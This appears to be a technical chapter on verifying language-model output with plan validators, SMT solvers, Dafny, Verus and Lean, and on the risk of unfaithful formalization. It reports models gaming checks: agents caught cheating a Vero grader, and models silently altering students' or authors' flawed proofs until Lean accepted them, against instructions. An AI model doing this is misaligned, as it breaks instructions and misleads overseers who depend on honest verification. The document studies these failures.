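| Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | All three hold. The hand now holds C, and nothing is on A. |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand still holds C, so the third condition fails. |
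| Put A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | The validator never gets this far. |

The validator rejects the plan and can report that the second action failed because the hand was not empty. The model can then repair the plan by putting C on the table before picking up A. If the plan ended with C on the table, every precondition would hold, but the validator would still reject it because A would not be on B.

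In one experiment, a language model received VAL's reports for up to 15 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the model then solved 70% of the problems in Logistics, a package-delivery task, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rarely proposed a plausible plan. Kambhampati prefers a validator to a person who keeps prompting the model, because a person who knows the right answer may unintentionally steer the model toward it.

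### Several critics at once

The LLM-Modulo design uses separate critics to check a plan's different requirements. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested it on four scheduling tasks. One task had 1,600 problems, each requiring a plan for a trip through three to ten cities. A format critic first checked that a program could read the model's answer. Three others then checked that each stay had the required length, that a flight existed for each leg, and that the traveler would be in the right city for every event. If any critic found an error, the controller sent the model its previous answer with a description of the error, for up to 10 rounds. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved by two leading models of the time.

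| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The critics helped much less on the longest trips. Of the 200 trips through ten cities, GPT-4o solved none alone and 6 with critics, while Claude solved 8 alone and 15 with critics. In the other three tasks, the gains on the hardest problems were at least about as large as the overall gains. For example, of the 100 meeting problems with ten friends, Claude solved 11 alone and 32 with critics.

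Gundawar and colleagues took their critics from the benchmarks' own scoring code. In ordinary use, someone would have to write the critics. The researchers found that GPT-4-Turbo could write them, and that after small corrections, such as fixing a function call, they worked as well as the originals.

A plan that passes is correct only in the respects that the critics check. In the meeting task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the two critics check only the plan's format and whether each meeting fits the friend's schedule and location. They could accept a plan with two meetings even if three were possible.

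### Testing a claim against written rules

A chatbot's answers about refunds or parental leave have to match its company's policy. If someone writes the policy as logical formulas, a solver can test the answers against it.

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It decides whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles formulas about numbers and other objects. A solver avoids trying all 2^n combinations of values for n true-or-false variables by setting one variable, working out which other values this forces, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. The search can still take too long, and SMT solvers sometimes return "unknown".

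To find out whether a claim C follows from the rules R and the facts of the case F, a program asks the solver about the opposite:

R ∧ F ∧ ¬C

The first query tests whether the rules and facts can all hold while the claim is false. If they cannot, the claim follows. A second query, R ∧ F ∧ C, tests whether the claim can be true given the rules and facts.

| R ∧ F ∧ ¬C | R ∧ F ∧ C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
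| Impossible | Possible | The claim follows from the rules |
| Possible | Impossible | The claim contradicts the rules |
| Possible | Possible | The rules do not settle the claim |
| Impossible | Impossible | The rules and facts contradict each other |

Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees who work full time and have at least 12 months of service, and to nobody else. A chatbot tells a full-time employee with 8 months of service that they qualify. Let L mean that the employee qualifies, T that they work full time, and m their months of service. The rule and the facts are

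L ↔ (T ∧ m ≥ 12),  T,  m = 8

If L is true, m must be at least 12, but m is 8. So the second query has no solution, and the chatbot's answer contradicts the policy. If the employee had not given their length of service, both queries would have solutions. The solver could return one for each, such as m = 14 and m = 8, and the chatbot could ask for the missing number.

A solver can also find the answer itself. In systems such as Logic-LM and LLM+P, both from 2023, the language model only translates the question into formal language, and a solver or planner works out the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues think this wastes the model's ability to suggest solutions. Their framework also uses models as translators, because the critics that check a plan often need it in a particular format, but another critic can check the syntax of each translation.

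Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that uses formal logic to check chatbot answers against written rules and reports why an answer is right or wrong (AWS, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*). The rules are a formal policy created by experts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). Customers can build the policy from ordinary documents and test it with sample questions and answers (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

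AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports "up to 99%" accuracy at detecting correct responses, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. It is a maximum, not an average, and it does not show how often the service accepts a wrong answer. The 2024 announcement promised definitive verification, but only the checking of the formulas can be definitive. A sound solver makes no logical mistakes, so the remaining errors probably arise when the service translates the policy or the answer into formulas.

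### Proving a program correct for every input

A program's specification states in a formal language what the program must do. Preconditions describe the inputs it has to handle, and postconditions describe what must be true of its output. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes the task of adding two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the result also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value is the sum of the inputs. The model has to work out how to do the addition.

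Unlike unit tests, which try only a sample of inputs, a program verifier proves that every input allowed by the preconditions gives an output that satisfies the postconditions. Consider a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise, return b

The postcondition is that the result r is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. In the first branch r is a, so the verifier has to prove that

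a ≥ b implies (a ≥ a and a ≥ b and (a = a or a = b))

It can use an SMT solver to search for values of a and b that make this false. If none exist, the branch is correct for every pair of numbers. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test.

Loops are harder to verify because they can repeat any number of times. The verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. For a loop that adds up a list, a suitable invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Once the loop has read the whole list, the total must equal the sum of all the items.

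The verifier can check an invariant but often can't find one, so the language model has to propose it. The model plays a similar role in AlphaGeometry, except that an invariant is a claim that can be false, so the verifier has to prove it.

Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, use SMT solvers. In Lean, the model usually writes the program and then proves a theorem about it using tactics. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models specifications for all three and asked for code and proof. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

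| Verifier | Best single model | Solved by the best model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models usually had little trouble writing the code but struggled with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because a Verus proof has to rule out overflow, where a result is too large for the computer's number format. They suspect that models did poorly in Lean because the Lean they were trained on was mostly mathematics. The researchers also inspected a sample of the solved tasks and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak, so a program could satisfy them without doing everything the task intended.

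### Verified programs in 2026

Within about a year, models could solve nearly all the tasks in several of these benchmarks. *VERINA* (2025) notes that high costs had limited formal verification to safety-critical software. Its benchmark contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, and the best model in the original tests proved only 4.9% of them in one attempt. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that their system, EasyProver, had proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks. On NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial software, it proved 588 of 600 statements and disproved 9.

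EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent can divide a proof among other agents, which can divide their parts in the same way. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so the results do not show how much using multiple agents helped.

They then built a harder test from programming puzzles. A model wrote solutions in Rust, the tool Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another model wrote statements about what the translated programs should do. The proofs had to handle details such as overflow and positions beyond the end of a list. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It could neither prove nor disprove the rest, so some of them may be false.

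In these tests, EasyProver received a finished program or a fixed statement. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set agents the harder task of writing both the code and the proofs for a whole software project. Their 43 projects contain 2,705 specifications and include blockchain protocols and distributed systems. In a small banking example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero.

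GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, completing 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a project counted only if the agent proved all of them, because any unproved specification could leave a bug undetected. The unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants.

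The median GPT-5.5 run ended with 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. In a few cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. The simpler algorithm met the same specifications, which did not require efficiency.

Ye and colleagues used other checks besides Lean to judge the results. Their grading program copied only the permitted parts of each submission into a fresh project and rejected proofs with unapproved axioms. Other checks, including one by an LLM judge, looked for tricks such as making the computer run code other than the code in the proof. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed, the grader had rejected the submission for cheating.

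### Converting zlib to Lean

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, February 2026) describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, to Lean with little human guidance. Kim Morrison, of the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment, and the result is called lean-zip.

Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, which then passed zlib's existing tests. Next, it stated and proved theorems about the code. The main one is that, for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level,

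decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Claude chose the size limit to make the proof easier, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. In the last step, still in progress, Claude was writing a faster version and proving that it gives the same results as the readable one.

A pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the main theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that lean-zip uses the zlib format or makes files smaller, but the tests give some evidence of both.

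In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes reported an independent test that used Claude to run lean-zip about 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. The test found no memory errors in the verified code but did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

Lean-zip's last step uses a simple program as the specification for a faster one, which can save people from writing a separate specification. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), slides from a March talk, gives a small example. He wrote a three-line function that changes every value in a tree-shaped data structure, and asked an AI model for a version without nested function calls. The model returned about 70 lines, including a proof that both versions always give the same result.

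Language models have also made this kind of work practical for individuals. ImperialViolet (2026) describes writing a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and using models to automate the proofs.

Companies usually want to keep their existing code, so they need another way to connect it to a proof. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), the slides from a second talk in May, describes two. Microsoft translates its cryptographic library SymCrypt from Rust into Lean and proves theorems about the translation. AWS has a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules. The model is about a tenth the size of the Rust program AWS runs in production, and every night AWS compares the two on about 100 million random inputs. AWS's theorems apply to the Lean model, and only these tests connect them to the Rust program.

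### Guarantees, costs and feedback

| Checker | What a pass guarantees | Main cost | Feedback after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | The plan reaches the goal if the action descriptions are right | Writing the action descriptions; each check is fast | The action that failed and the missing condition |
| SAT or SMT solver | The claim follows from the formal rules | Writing the rules; a search may run out of time | A case in which the rules hold and the claim is false |
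| Dafny or Verus | The code meets its specification for every allowed input | Writing specifications and invariants; solver time | The condition that the verifier could not prove |
| Lean | The same, with a proof that the kernel has checked | Writing specifications and often very long proofs | The remaining goals and known facts after each tactic |

A plan validator or SMT solver can show that a candidate is wrong by finding an action that fails or a case that breaks the rules. When a program verifier fails to verify code, the code may be wrong, but the model may also have produced a poor invariant or not found the proof.

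The verifiers also differ in which software users have to trust. Dafny and Verus depend on a large SMT solver, while Lean's kernel checks the finished proof itself. De Moura, who also worked on the SMT solver Z3, adds that solver-based proofs often break after a software update or a harmless rewording of the specification.

He also argues that Lean gives a model better feedback, because a solver that returns only pass or fail doesn't help the model decide what to try next. Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 results do not support this for short programs, since models did far better in Dafny than in Lean. But they showed each model the state of its Lean proof only about five times per task, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly. EasyProver's agents could consult Lean throughout their work, and they settled every task in VERINA, where Bursuc and colleagues' nine models together solved 25.4%.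 EasyProver also had a newer model, far more computation and credit for disproofs, so the comparison can't show how much the feedback helped.

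## Translating the problem into the checker's language

A checker certifies a formal statement, so a person or program must first translate the question into one, a step called formalization. If the formal statement differs from the intended question, even a correct proof of it answers the wrong question, and the error can pass every later check.

### Translating geometry problems

Chervonyi and colleagues give the example of proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. In AlphaGeometry's language, the goal becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle from BA to BC equals the angle from CB to CA. These angles are directed, so if a translator swapped CB and CA, the goal would be false in every isosceles triangle. AlphaGeometry would catch that mistake because it tests the goal in the diagram's coordinates before it starts a proof, but it would miss a mistake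 that leaves the goal true.

People translated all 30 problems in AlphaGeometry's original test. Chervonyi and colleagues call the need for manual translation a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. They consider formalization much harder than translating between human languages, because the translator often has to restate the problem in another form and resolve ambiguities in the original.

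The AlphaGeometry2 team translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them to Gemini as examples. Gemini then translated each new problem five times, and a final call to the model merged the five versions into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. A fully automatic system using this method could therefore have solved at most 33, compared with the 42 that AlphaGeometry2 solved from translations written by people.

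### Problem 1 from the 2004 IMO

People can also change a problem when they translate it. Problem 1 from 2004 starts with an acute triangle ABC in which AB and AC have different lengths. The circle with diameter BC meets AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R share a point on side BC.

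In the formal version, P is a common point of the two circles, and the goal is to prove that P, B and C are collinear. This would only show that P is on the line through B and C, which extends beyond the side BC. None of the nine predicates in AlphaGeometry's original language can express the order of points on a line, so the formal version lacks the requirement that P lie between B and C.

AlphaGeometry's proof didn't need O to be the midpoint of BC, so Trinh and colleagues describe the result as a more general theorem. A theorem with fewer premises covers the original only if its conclusion is at least as strong, and this one's conclusion is weaker. Trinh and colleagues mention the gap but count the problem as solved.

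A person can quickly fill the gap by noting that P also lies on the bisector of angle A, which runs inside the triangle and so meets BC between B and C. DDAR can't derive this because its equations don't distinguish this bisector from the external one, which meets the line BC outside the triangle.

### How Lean statements go wrong

Lean can express the order of points and almost any other mathematical condition, but a translator can still choose the wrong one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, is compact.) For a function f on a nonempty compact set K, the conclusion is

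∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

In words, K contains a point x at which f is at least as large as at every point y of K. A translator might forget to require that K is nonempty. The statement would then be false, since an empty set contains no x. Or the translator might reverse the order of "there is" and "for all":

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Now x can be different for each y, so one can always choose x = y. The statement is therefore true of every function, including those with no maximum.

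Lean accepts both wrong versions as well-formed statements. The missing condition is easier to discover because every attempt to prove the false statement will fail. The reversed version is more dangerous because it has a very short proof, which Lean will accept.

Other errors come from definitions that differ from ordinary usage. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where mathematicians would leave an expression undefined. For example, it defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that went wrong for this reason. The textbook stated that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It assumed that the matrices had inverses, but the translation left this out. In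 Mathlib, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. One LLM judge gave the translation 10 out of 10 and another gave it 6. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

Premises can also contradict each other. Suppose a problem concerns a complex number x with x² = −1, and the translation declares x to be a real number. No such real number exists, so every claim about x follows from the premises, including x = 5, and Lean will accept a proof of any such claim.

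Developers now write instructions that warn against these errors. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for a model that translates theorems and proofs into Lean. The instructions forbid weakening a conclusion, adding premises, or building the conclusion into a definition. If the model can't prove the faithful statement, it has to leave the proof unfinished and report this.

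### How often translations are faithful

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra and had models translate them into Lean without proving them. They accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean code, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored it at least 9 out of 10. In audits, people agreed with about 96% of the acceptances they checked but only about 80% of the rejections, so the judges were too strict more often than too lenient.

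The table shows results for one older model, with and without tools, and for two newer models. The last column covers translations that compiled but that the judges rejected.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
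| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

Human reviewers identified the real errors in the row for GPT-5.2 with tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified them in the other three rows, after Zhang and colleagues had compared this method with human verdicts. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer models.

Skill at proving theorems in Lean did not carry over to translation. Two models specialized in writing Lean proofs acceptably translated only about 5% to 6% of the statements. They often failed because they tried to prove the statement instead of translating it.

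The tools allowed GPT-5.2 to look up Mathlib's definitions, request a draft from a specialized model, and run Lean to see its error messages. The error messages had the largest effect. Adding only these messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were not accepted as faithful also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean reports no errors may change what the statement means. When GPT-5.2 had access to error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of its translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

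GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to make far fewer errors. In one of the few the reviewers found, Opus translated a theorem about the number of different commutative groups with n elements. Lean interpreted the translation as comparing every group by the same standard multiplication, so the count was always 1, even for n = 4, where it should be 2.

The true error rate of these two models is unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the AI reviewers had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in the older translations. The textbooks are public, so the models may also have seen them during training.

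As translations improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections will be mistaken. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of all translations are unfaithful, 79% of the translations it rejects are unfaithful, but that share falls to 8% if 1% of all translations are unfaithful.

### Testing a translation

Type checking is the easiest test to run. For example, Lean rejects a statement that multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes. But a statement can pass and still have the wrong meaning, as the extreme value theorem example shows.

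Back-translation tests whether a formal statement means the same as the original. In the version that *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes, one model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and another judges whether the back-translation implies the original and vice versa. The first implication is the essential one, because a proof of a stronger statement also proves the original. AlphaGeometry's version of the 2004 problem would fail it, since a point on the line BC need not lie between B and C. Back-translation can also hide an error. If the model translates Mathlib's matrix inverse as just "the inverse", the judge may see no difference from the textbook.

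Lean can compare two translations of the same statement by trying to prove each from the other. Zhang and colleagues tested 183 pairs of accepted translations this way, and Lean confirmed that 113 were equivalent. The search for a proof was limited, so the other 70 pairs might be equivalent too. Even equivalent translations may be unfaithful, because both may contain the same error.

Another test is to prove sanity lemmas, which are facts that are already known or should be easy to derive if the translation is right. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, which is the known value. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll also report a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, using Mathlib's definitions of zeta and related functions. A wrong definition would be unlikely to give both results. A user can also check for contradictory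 premises by asking a prover to derive something false from them, such as 0 = 1. If the prover succeeds, the translation is wrong.

Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can also read the statement, but experts don't always agree on what counts as faithful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

### When the written proof needs checking

These tests concern the statement of a theorem. A student or the author of a paper may also want to know whether a written proof is correct. Translating the whole proof into Lean doesn't necessarily answer that, because the translating model may repair a mistake or find a different proof.

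Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a deliberately wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean's check confirmed the theorem, but anyone who took it as confirming the original argument would have been misled.

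Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. Lean's verification of the main theorem still stands, but the paper's own argument needs the same review as any other.

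They also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, and that this task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result does not predict how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

Silent repairs matter most in teaching, where the purpose is to find the student's mistakes. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (*LeanSide*, 2026) tested a system for checking proofs in an undergraduate linear algebra course. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models split it into small steps, translate each step into a Lean lemma and try to prove the lemmas one by one. Another model, without access to the student's proof, translates the Lean statements back into ordinary language so the student can check whether the system translated each step correctly.

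In the study, 23 students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 correct, 57 to contain an error, and the other 24 incomplete but otherwise correct. LeanSide mistranslated only 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases it had repaired a small mistake, such as a missing transpose that made the sizes of two matrices incompatible. Lean rejected the step as written, so the model changed it until Lean accepted it, although it was instructed to preserve students' errors.

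The back-translations helped students notice these changes. They recognized 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions they found a mistake of their own because LeanSide had corrected it. In three cases students missed a mistranslation, usually because LeanSide had proved the altered step and marked it green.

LeanSide very rarely accepted a bad proof, but it reported errors in 11 of the 56 correct proofs and marked another 4 as incomplete. Some of these false rejections happened because its prover, which Guo and colleagues had chosen for speed, could not prove a valid step. LeanSide also accepted one incorrect step without checking it, because a model had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact.

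### A format between prose and Lean

Translating a research proof into Lean can require definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, avoid this requirement by translating proofs into a structured form of ordinary language. A model divides the proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It can also compare the result with the original proof and correct any differences.

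A language model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results that module cites are correct. Another call to the model assesses the reported errors, so that the system doesn't reject a sound proof because of a typo. The system can repeat the process several times and accept a proof only if it passes every time.

In one proof for problem 6 from the 2024 IMO, an early lemma stated that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since a set containing 1 and −2 can satisfy the lemma. The checker found the error because the module had to specify exactly which result it used.

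Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with a model that read the whole proof at once. On 200 model-written proofs of competition problems, both found around 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but the modular method reported fewer false errors. It also found many more of the known errors in 100 research papers, which are longer and harder to check in one reading. A language model still gives the final verdict, so that verdict carries no guarantee, unlike Lean's.

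### What a software specification leaves out

People who verify software also have to decide which properties to prove and which parts of a program to include. The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. This covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send a file made some other way.

kirancodes found that such a file could crash the program. A ZIP file has a header that gives the size of the compressed data inside. The test produced a 156-byte file whose header claimed a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the claim with the file's actual size. The error was in the archive parser, the part that reads these headers, and nobody had proved any theorems about it.

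The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It computed this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to a small number if n is close to 2^64. With n = 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, which could overwrite other parts of memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

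Proving a property of the parser, for instance that it never reserves more memory than the file's size justifies, could have prevented the first bug. No theorem about lean-zip could have prevented the second, because the proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

### What a person still has to read

A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof but has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, which may need thousands of lemmas that don't appear in the statement. A lemma with the wrong meaning may be useless for the proof, but it can't change the theorem that the checker verifies.

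In the extreme example of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is 17 million lines long, but Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes only a few. It states that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib has to give it some value. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put this statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could alter its meaning. Two programs then confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge had proved. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's definitions.

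For a verified program, the reader also needs to know which parts the theorems cover and under what assumptions. Lean-zip's main theorem fits in a few lines of code, but those lines don't show that the archive parser is unverified.

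## Where symbolic checking cannot be done

Symbolic checking has worked best in geometry, formal mathematics and software with precise specifications. Elsewhere it can fail because the engine's language lacks a term that a programmer could add, or because nobody can define what a right answer would be.

### Problems the engine cannot express

Six of the 50 IMO geometry problems (12%) in AlphaGeometry2's test lie outside its formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues write that the language does not cover solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations, or figures with n points, where n can be any positive whole number.

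Most of these gaps could be closed with more engineering. For example, the original AlphaGeometry's language could not express the problem of finding an angle's size or the statement that one length is the sum of two others. Chervonyi and colleagues added predicates for both. Solid geometry would need a third coordinate in the diagram and a new set of rules. Inequalities would need deeper changes, because DDAR's rules mostly derive equalities.

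Problems about an arbitrary number of points, n, are the hardest to add. DDAR works on a diagram with a fixed number of points, so it might prove a theorem for 5 points or for 50, but not for every n. That usually takes induction, which includes showing that if the theorem is true for n points, it is also true for n + 1. Lean can check such proofs, but the generator can't use DDAR to help produce them.

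An engine can also lack the rules for a problem that its language can express. The two problems that AlphaGeometry2 attempted but did not solve require inversion, projective geometry or the radical axis. Projective geometry studies properties that survive when a figure is projected onto another plane. The radical axis of two circles is a line of points from which the tangents to both circles have equal length. InternGeometry has solved both problems, so better engineering can overcome this limitation too.

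*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that systems writing in prose reached gold-medal level in 2025. These systems are not limited to problems that a formal language can express, so they can attempt solid geometry as readily as any other subject, but no symbolic engine checks their work.

### Decidable, but too expensive

For much of geometry, a program can in principle determine whether any statement is true or false. The logician Alfred Tarski published such a procedure in 1948 for elementary geometry, which consists of statements about a fixed number of points that can be written with coordinates, using addition, multiplication, comparisons such as "less than", and the words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". This includes inequalities and solid geometry, but not theorems about n points for every n.

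Tarski's procedure removes "for all" and "there exists" one at a time, replacing each with a condition on the remaining variables. For example, the statement

there exists a number x such that x² + bx + c = 0

is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. Once the procedure has removed every variable, only comparisons between numbers remain, and a program can evaluate those.

The difficulty is the computing time. In 1988 James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved that any general method for this kind of elimination takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Most geometry theorems use only "for all", which makes them easier than the worst case, but known general methods can still take exponential time, and a figure with 10 points has 20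 coordinates.

Wu's method and Gröbner bases are cheaper because they handle only equations. The altitude theorem shows how they work. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (a, h), and let D = (x, y) be the point where the altitudes from B and C meet. The premises are

(c − a)x − hy = 0  (BD is perpendicular to AC)
a(x − c) + hy = 0  (CD is perpendicular to AB)

Since BC is horizontal, AD is perpendicular to it if x = a. Adding the two premises cancels y and leaves

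c(x − a) = 0

B and C are different points, so c is not 0 and x must equal a. This proof doesn't use the auxiliary point E that DDAR needed.

Wu's method makes the calculation routine. It first rewrites the premises so that each equation brings in one new unknown. Here c(x − a) = 0 contains only x, and the second premise then adds y. The method then divides the goal's polynomial, x − a, by these equations in turn, and a remainder of zero proves the theorem. To avoid fractions, it may first have to multiply the goal by a quantity such as c, and the proof then assumes that this quantity is not 0. The method therefore lists the degenerate figures that the theorem excludes, and Sinha and colleagues count this among its strengths. They also point out that it works in three or more dimensions, where rule-based methods need far more effort.

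A Gröbner basis is another rewriting of the premises. Dividing a polynomial by it leaves no remainder exactly when the polynomial is a combination of the original ones. To prove a theorem with it, one can assume that the goal is false and derive a contradiction. In the example, if x ≠ a, then t(x − a) = 1 for some number t, and since c ≠ 0, sc = 1 for some number s. Multiplying c(x − a) = 0 by st gives 1 = 0, so the goal must be true.

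Wu's method and the Gröbner basis method both multiply polynomials repeatedly, and in harder problems the polynomials can become very large. Multiplying two polynomials with 1,000 terms each can produce a million terms. Trinh and colleagues note that either method can in theory decide all 30 problems in AlphaGeometry's test. Given 48 hours per problem, Wu's method decided 10 and Gröbner bases decided 4.

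Better engineering can remove part of this obstacle. Sinha and colleagues, who later solved 15 problems with Wu's method, still describe the available software as slow and limited in the constructions it accepts. They also cite Peter Novotný, who used Gröbner bases to prove 11 of 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003, although he first had to add by hand the conditions that exclude degenerate figures. Faster programs and more memory will solve more problems, but Davenport and Heintz's result means that no program can perform Tarski's general elimination efficiently in every case.

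### No procedure works for every program

No checker can always reach the right verdict about computer programs, even with unlimited time. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties of what a program computes, such as "it returns the larger of two numbers". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide whether every given program has it.

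The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if it doesn't stop, and run forever if it does. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

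No checker can always decide whether a program returns the larger of two numbers. For any program M, we can write a program Q that first runs M and then returns the larger of its two inputs. Q is correct exactly when M stops, because if M runs forever, Q never returns anything. A checker that could always decide whether Q is correct could therefore always decide whether M stops, which Turing showed no program can do. The same construction works for other properties.

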